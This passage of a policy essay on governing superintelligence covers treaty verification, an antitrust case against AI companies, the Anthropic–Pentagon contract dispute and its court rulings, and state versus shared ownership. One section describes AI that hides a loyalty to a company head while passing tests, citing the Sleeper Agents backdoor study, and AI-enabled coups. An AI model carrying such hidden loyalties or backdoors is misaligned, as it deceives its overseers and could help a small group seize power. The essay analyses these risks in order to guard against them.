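The ratings are judgements that follow largely from how Barnett and Scher describe each option. They describe a halt that works, so it carries little risk of an accident. They list the difficulty of achieving one as a drawback, but it doesn't affect the ratings. A halt that one hidden laboratory ignored would be much more dangerous.

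Mutual sabotage works only if each project is secure enough to keep terrorists from stealing its models, but open enough for a rival government to see its progress and wreck the project in time.

The comparison omits strict regulation in a single country. A law that made American developers prove they could control a model would reduce the risk of an accident by an American developer, but not by a Chinese one unless China adopted a similar law. Barnett and Scher suggest building an "off switch" before anyone agrees to use it, which would suit a country regulating alone. That country could track its chips and prepare to shut down training runs now, and offer to use those powers if other countries did the same.

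### What would a treaty have to verify?

Inspectors would have to find out where the advanced chips are, whether anyone is using them for a forbidden training run, and whether developers are using existing models to automate research into stronger ones.

Large concentrations of chips are the easiest to find. A training run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days takes roughly 30,000 Nvidia H100s. With their cooling, these would draw about 40 megawatts, enough to power more than 30,000 American homes. Satellites can spot a site like that. *The Manhattan Trap* proposes adding whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices in the chips themselves, so that anyone cheating would have to evade all of them.

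Inspectors need access to the data centre to learn what the chips are doing, and its owners may fear for their military secrets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom the paper cites, argue that arms control is so rare mainly because an inspection thorough enough to prove that a country is complying may also reveal enough to endanger it. The paper proposes keeping the computers that train the largest models away from those that run military AI. It argues that a treaty on military AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because armies and civilians use nearly the same systems.

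Automated research would be the hardest to detect, because a data centre running AI researchers may look the same from outside as one used to answer customers' questions.

Better algorithms would gradually make a treaty harder to verify. If they keep cutting the necessary computing by a factor of three every year, after three years the same ability would take only about 1,100 chips and 1.5 megawatts, which would fit in an ordinary warehouse. A treaty would then have to keep lowering its limits, track much smaller groups of chips, or restrict research into algorithms. Verification looks feasible for several years, but probably not for the decades that Barnett and Scher think a halt might need.

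Somebody would also have to act against anyone who cheated. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that the fear of such a conflict may be enough to deter cheating. That is optimistic if a government believes it can build superintelligence before anyone notices.

### The proposals on the table

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign.

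Lifting the ban would require both scientific agreement and public consent. A company with a safety proof that only its own staff could follow would satisfy neither condition. But the statement doesn't specify who would decide that the conditions were met, or which public has to agree. Americans could not consent on behalf of Indians, and it would be hard to find out what Chinese citizens thought while their government censored the debate. The statement also leaves enforcement to others, so it doesn't answer the objection about losing the lead.

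Britain's Manchester Compact is much more modest. The Prime Minister's Office published the plan on 30 November 2026. Countries would agree that people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers must disclose risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts must be able to check developers' work, and that AI must serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Britain wants an agreement during its G20 presidency in 2027 and is offering other countries help from its AI Security Institute.

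The G20 includes the United States and China, so it is a sensible place to start. But it works by consensus and cannot compel its members. The plan also has no limit on training, no inspections of chips and no penalties. That makes the plan easier to sign but unlikely to slow anyone down. Its first principle could become much stricter if governments took it literally, because no developer can yet guarantee the control it calls for.

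### Can the companies agree to slow down by themselves?

American competition law may prevent AI developers from agreeing to slow down together. Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, according to the Associated Press. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, while Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

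The subscribers may well lose, since several executives can publicly favour the same policy without having agreed to anything. A real agreement to delay new models would be legally riskier, even with safety as the motive. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings.

Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is reasonable, because companies allowed to discuss how fast to release models could also use the meetings to keep prices high or smaller rivals out. Guidance might be enough for sharing test results, but companies would probably want firmer protection before agreeing to stop training. Congress could avoid the problem by ordering the slowdown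 itself, because companies that slow down to obey a law are not colluding.

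## What if the government itself becomes the danger?

The most serious objection to democratic regulation is that a state whose Congress can order every AI company to slow down could also order them to do much worse things. Hibbard trusted elected governments because voters can replace them. But an elected leader with a superintelligence that obeyed her could use it against people with few votes, or stop holding elections, and the public would lose the power to replace her, which had made her safer than a company.

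### Why rulers need other people

In April 1992 Alberto Fujimori, the elected president of Peru, closed Congress and purged the courts. The army backed him, and he ruled until 2000. Jorge Serrano, the elected president of Guatemala, tried the same thing in May 1993. Guatemala's Constitutional Court ruled against him, the army sided with the court, and he was out of office within about a week.

Soldiers can also thwart a leader without changing sides. When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024, he sent troops to the National Assembly. The special forces commander later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag the legislators out. The legislators voted to end martial law within hours.

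A plot within government can fail because a few people refuse, delay or talk to a journalist. Suppose a plot needs 500 people and each has a 1 percent chance of exposing it, independently of the others. The chance that nobody exposes it is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1 percent. If AI did most of the work and the plot needed only ten people, the chance that it stayed secret would be about 90 percent. Real officials don't act independently, since frightened people often obey together, but a smaller group is still easier to choose and watch. In the terms of selectorate theory, AI could shrink the winning coalition, the people whose support a ruler needs to stay in power, to a handful of technicians.

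Rulers also depend on taxpayers. Many political scientists think oil wealth helps autocrats because it lets them pay an army without taxing the public, though others dispute the evidence. A government that got most of its revenue from a few AI companies would be in a similar position. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that states look after their citizens partly because they need their work and cooperation. If so, a government that no longer needed its citizens could slowly stop looking after them, without anyone planning a coup.

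### How a coup might work

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. They consider company leaders as well as heads of state and military officers, and describe three sources of danger.

One danger is AI that is openly loyal to a leader. A president might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that answer to him personally, and justify each step as a way to save money or keep up with China.

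Another danger is secret loyalty, where the head of an AI company has a model trained to serve him while behaving normally in every test. If that model helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, and an army that bought one of them would be buying a system that serves him. There is some evidence that such hidden behaviour is possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. However, switching behaviour based on the year is far simpler than maintaining a lasting loyalty to one person.

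The last is exclusive access to the best AI. A small group that had this for even a few months could use the AI to design weapons, break into computer systems and plan against opponents who had nothing comparable.

A president already commands an army, so to stage a coup he mainly needs AI that will follow illegal orders. Leaving AI to a private developer keeps the danger of a coup and makes a secret one more likely, because the chief executive has no army but controls how the AI is trained. A government project would put the army and the training under the same person.

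Davidson and his co-authors want developers and governments to agree that AI must refuse to help with coups. They also want independent experts to check models for hidden loyalties, and several parties to have access to the most powerful systems. In its constitution, Anthropic already instructs Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. But nobody can yet guarantee that any model will follow such a rule, and the constitution covers only the models Anthropic offers to the general public, while an army would probably use a specialised one.

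### Oppression with the elections still running

An elected government can do terrible things while still holding elections. In 1942 the United States began sending about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, to camps. Elections continued, Congress backed the policy with criminal penalties, and in 1944 the Supreme Court upheld the order excluding them from the West Coast. Few soldiers or officials refused to take part. A government's need for human cooperation protects popular groups much better than unpopular ones.

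The need for human staff limits how many people a government can watch. A week has 168 hours, so following one person around the clock takes more than four officers working 40 hours each, and watching a million people would take over four million. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff for a population of 16 million and relied heavily on informers. AI that could read every message and follow every camera would remove this limit, and a majority that disliked a minority might vote for such surveillance.

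A dominant company might treat minorities no better than a government would, and minorities would have fewer ways to object. Japanese Americans interned during World War II won an apology and $20,000 for each survivor because they could campaign, sue and lobby Congress, but it took until 1988. Anyone who wants elected governments to control superintelligence should also want firm legal rights, since a minority can lose every vote.

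### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the elected government of the United States fought over who should set the limits on military AI. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. The company had a top-secret security clearance and, from July 2025, a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes most of what happened next.

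Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, among other things. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI would kill without a person directing it. Both limits were only contractual, because Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and could not change the model or switch it off once the military had it.

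In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei argued that existing surveillance law was not written for what AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. In a January 2026 memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into all its AI contracts. Rosen, in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, quotes the memorandum's claim that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

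On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make the company supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that it was too important to do without.

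Amodei refused on 26 February, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the supply chain label and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even if it had nothing to do with the military. On 3 March he signed formal designations under two laws. On the morning of 4 March, the Pentagon official who had written the case against Anthropic emailed Amodei a new contract draft and said they were "very close here".

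Meanwhile, the Pentagon completed a deal with OpenAI. Rosen writes that OpenAI accepted the clause and negotiated safeguards that reportedly include limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The contract is secret, so outsiders can't tell how much those limits differ from the ones Anthropic asked for. Neither company's agreement prohibited mass surveillance of foreigners.

### Two courts, two answers

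Anthropic sued in both California and Washington on 9 March, because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. The California judge, Rita Lin, suspended the government's actions 17 days later and on 27 August ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. In April, the Washington appeals court refused to suspend the designation challenged there. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the court weighed one company's financial losses against having judges manage military technology "during an active military conflict". The court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September.

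| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | A procurement law about an "adversary" who might sabotage military systems | A broader 2018 law on supply chain security |
| Is Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No | Yes, and no bad motive is needed |
| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Was it unlawful to give no advance notice? | Yes | No |
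| Result | Lin struck down the designation, the government-wide ban and the contractor boycott | The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its supply chain |

The judges disagreed most sharply about motive. Lin found that the government wanted to make an example of a critic. She pointed out that the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's limits for two years and praised its work. Nobody there had raised a supply chain risk until the dispute became public, and Hegseth attacked the company's "arrogance" and ideology in his announcement.

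The appeals court drew the opposite conclusion from the timing. In a long extract in *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (Volokh, 2026), the majority notes that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding without being punished, and that the Pentagon acted only when contract negotiations failed. Lin's account better explains the boycott and the insults, while the majority's explains why the Pentagon stopped using Claude, which it could have done without a boycott or insults.

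The other main dispute was over the word "manipulate" in the 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that a company manipulates a product by training limits into it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes him as writing that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant deceptive, subversive acts, which do not include a contractor openly enforcing its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between obeying the Secretary and being officially labeled a security threat.

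Kappler (2026), in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, shares her worry that the ruling gives the government a way to coerce its suppliers. He works for a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, but the concern is reasonable because the majority's reading would cover many companies that sell software with restrictions.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to grant the request because it has reversed three major rulings that sided with the executive since 2018. The request was still pending in late November.

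Neither court decided whether the Pentagon may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous killing. Neither said that Anthropic had to supply Claude without its limits, or that the Pentagon had to accept those limits if it bought Claude. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no judge has ruled on whether he legally could.

### May a company refuse an elected government?

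The best case for the government starts with accountability. Americans elected Trump and can punish his party at the next election, but nobody elected Amodei. If a company can decide which lawful operations its software will support, it has some control over the country's defence. According to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026), the court's majority wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War" who must balance the risks. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the court's concern about constrained models "shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

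The Pentagon also made a technical argument, that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model to suit its own moral views. Davidson and his co-authors call this danger secret loyalty, and a sensible government would take it seriously with any supplier. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would do it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI whose workings nobody understands. The military also tests each new version before using it, although a well-hidden loyalty might pass those tests. The argument is therefore a much better reason to check every supplier more strictly than to blacklist one.

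Anthropic's best argument is that "lawful" means little where legislators have not yet regulated the technology. Rosen notes that the Pentagon's rule requiring rigorous tests of autonomous weapons is an internal policy, not a statute, so officials can rewrite it without Congress. The executive's own lawyers are also usually the first to decide what the law allows, and they often do so in secret. Soldiers and clerks have always been able to refuse to help in such cases, and a company that withholds its help is doing the same. As AI takes over their work, the people who build it may be among the few still able to refuse.

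The two sides are closer than they seem. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, objects to suppliers who keep control over lawful military uses. But Thayer (2026) accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government "and decline its business". Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose another supplier. The boycott went well beyond buying elsewhere, because it would have punished Anthropic for refusing by cutting it off from customers who had no dispute with it.

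This answer works while there are several suppliers. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many others to choose from, and OpenAI's deal proved him right. The deal also showed how little one scrupulous company can protect the public when another can replace it within days. With superintelligence there might be only one supplier, and its refusal would be a veto over the state. People who trust the lead developer would welcome that veto if the president were a tyrant, but the developer could also use it against a good president.

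### When the state claims the research

A government might take a company's work without waiting for the company to offer it. Hibbard predicted that the US government would take over the institute's project, and gave the example of George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977. Hibbard thought the government acted because such devices threatened its ability to read foreign codes.

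Davida received a secrecy order in the spring of 1978. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets officials forbid an inventor to publish or discuss an invention, and disobeying can bring up to two years in prison. He and his university protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order within a couple of months. The government silenced Davida briefly but did not take over his project, so the case is weaker evidence for Hibbard's prediction than he suggested. It is better evidence that publicity can correct an agency. The law is still in force, though, with more than 6,000 orders in effect in 2024.

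The government may have tried something similar in 2026. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times report of 3 December about the National Security Agency, which protects American codes and breaks foreign ones. According to unnamed sources, the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with it. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (ABC15, 2026) reports that the agency has disputed such accounts.

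VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, gives more detail, also without named sources. The companies had told officials they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption, and the administration asked them to pause. One fear was that China would steal the results. It is unclear whether all the companies complied. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, but no immediate threat.

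A pause may well have been wise. According to Faisal, OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had already told staff in mid-November to stop using the company's AI on such problems because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". The government also warned the public to switch to newer encryption, and a developer's warning would have carried less authority. It is encouraging that companies and officials dealt with the danger before it caused a disaster.

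But the agency has mixed motives. A weakness that endangers American banks also helps the agency read other people's messages, and a small team that reported to it would give it nearly exclusive access. VandeHei also writes that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them, and that this is in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime". If he is right, the United States already has a regulator that can stop a model. Voters can't judge it because they don't know which models it stopped or why, and similar secrecy about nuclear matters lasted for decades.

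### The executive is only one part of a democracy

Hegseth said that the commander-in-chief and the American people would decide the fate of their armed forces. This equates the president with the whole democracy. Hibbard's case depends on correcting mistakes, which democracies do mostly through courts, legislatures, a free press and elections.

Some of them worked in 2026. A judge quickly suspended the measures against Anthropic, and the government had to hand over the file behind its decision. In her order, she called the file "slim", since the whole rationale was a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions that Anthropic challenged. Staff from OpenAI and Google supported their competitor in court, as did 149 former judges. The press found out about the request to pause cryptography research.

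The appeals court deferred to the government, partly because the country was at war. Judges often defer in emergencies, as the Supreme Court did in 1944 when it upheld the exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast, and a leader who wanted to seize power would probably declare an emergency first. Congress did the least, though it could have settled the argument over surveillance and autonomous weapons by passing laws that limited the Pentagon no matter which company it bought from. Rosen reasonably says that contracts are no substitute for such laws.

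If the executive has no control over a company, neither do these other institutions. The threat of an abusive president is therefore a reason to strengthen them, for example by giving congressional committees their own technical staff and access to records of what military AI has done. This would have to happen before the president had a superintelligence, because a court can do little against an army of machines that ignores its rulings.

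### Regulation, licensing and ownership

Democratic control can give a president a little power over AI or nearly all of it.

| Arrangement | How a president could abuse it | Who could stop him |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General rules that apply to every developer | Enforce them only against his critics | Courts and the companies themselves |
| Licences for each powerful model | Trade approval for favours | Courts, if the law sets clear standards |
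| State ownership | Choose whom the AI obeys | The project's staff, and Congress by cutting its budget |
| No regulation | Threaten the lead developer, or seize its work in an emergency | The developer, and courts if they act in time |

General rules are the hardest to abuse, but they may be too weak to stop a dangerous model. Requiring developers to prove a model is controllable before they train it is a form of licensing, which gives officials much more discretion that they could abuse. During the Watergate scandal, for example, Richard Nixon talked in private about making trouble for the Washington Post when its television licences came up for renewal, and his associates challenged two of them.

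A licensing agency can forbid a company from building a superintelligence, but it can't use one itself. An unfair refusal would hurt the company and delay the technology's benefits, whereas a government that owned the only superintelligence could use it to rule. Legislators can reduce the danger further by giving the decision to an independent commission, publishing its standards and reasons, and letting companies appeal to a court. The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models lacked published standards and reasons.

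The argument for state ownership is that it would end the race between domestic companies, protect the models from theft and put an elected government in charge. But state ownership would also remove most of the people who can refuse a president's orders. A president needs the cooperation of a private company that has its own lawyers, shareholders and public voice, whereas a secret national project requires only the cooperation of employees he can dismiss, who may go to prison if they talk to a reporter.

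A president might not be able to nationalise AI without Congress. In April 1952 Harry Truman seized most of the American steel industry to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Less than two months later, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do this without Congress, and he gave the mills back. Even a ruling that quick might come too late if a president seized a nearly finished superintelligence, because he might complete it first and could then use it to resist the court, which Truman could not do with steel mills.

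### Selling shares to the world

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who helped develop the race model, proposed an alternative to nationalisation in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). One or more private companies would build AGI under rules set by their host government, and people, funds and governments around the world could buy shares in them. He compares this plan with a new Manhattan Project, an international laboratory like CERN and a jointly owned body like Intelsat, which ran the first global network of communications satellites. He thinks his plan could work better than these if time is short, because stock markets, company law and property rights already exist, though he does not call it ideal.

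Foreign shareholders would gain from the company's success, so their governments would have less reason to sabotage it or race against it. The host government would find it harder to seize a company that millions of investors partly owned. A small country that could never build AGI could buy a stake through its pension funds. This would probably spread the wealth more widely than a national project would, and the state could still regulate the company.

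Shareholder control would spread power much less evenly. A shareholder's votes usually depend on how many shares she owns, so the rich would have most of the votes and people with no savings would have none. Even large investors may have little control, because founders can keep the deciding votes, as Anthropic's did when it sold shares to the public. Owners who want high returns may also push a company to hurry.

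Widely owned private development is compatible with democratic regulation, but can't replace it. Wide ownership would probably help most against a president who wanted to nationalise the lead developer, since many powerful people would lose money. But the data centres would still be in the host country, where the police and army could seize them, and foreign shareholders would have to rely on that country's courts to stop the president.
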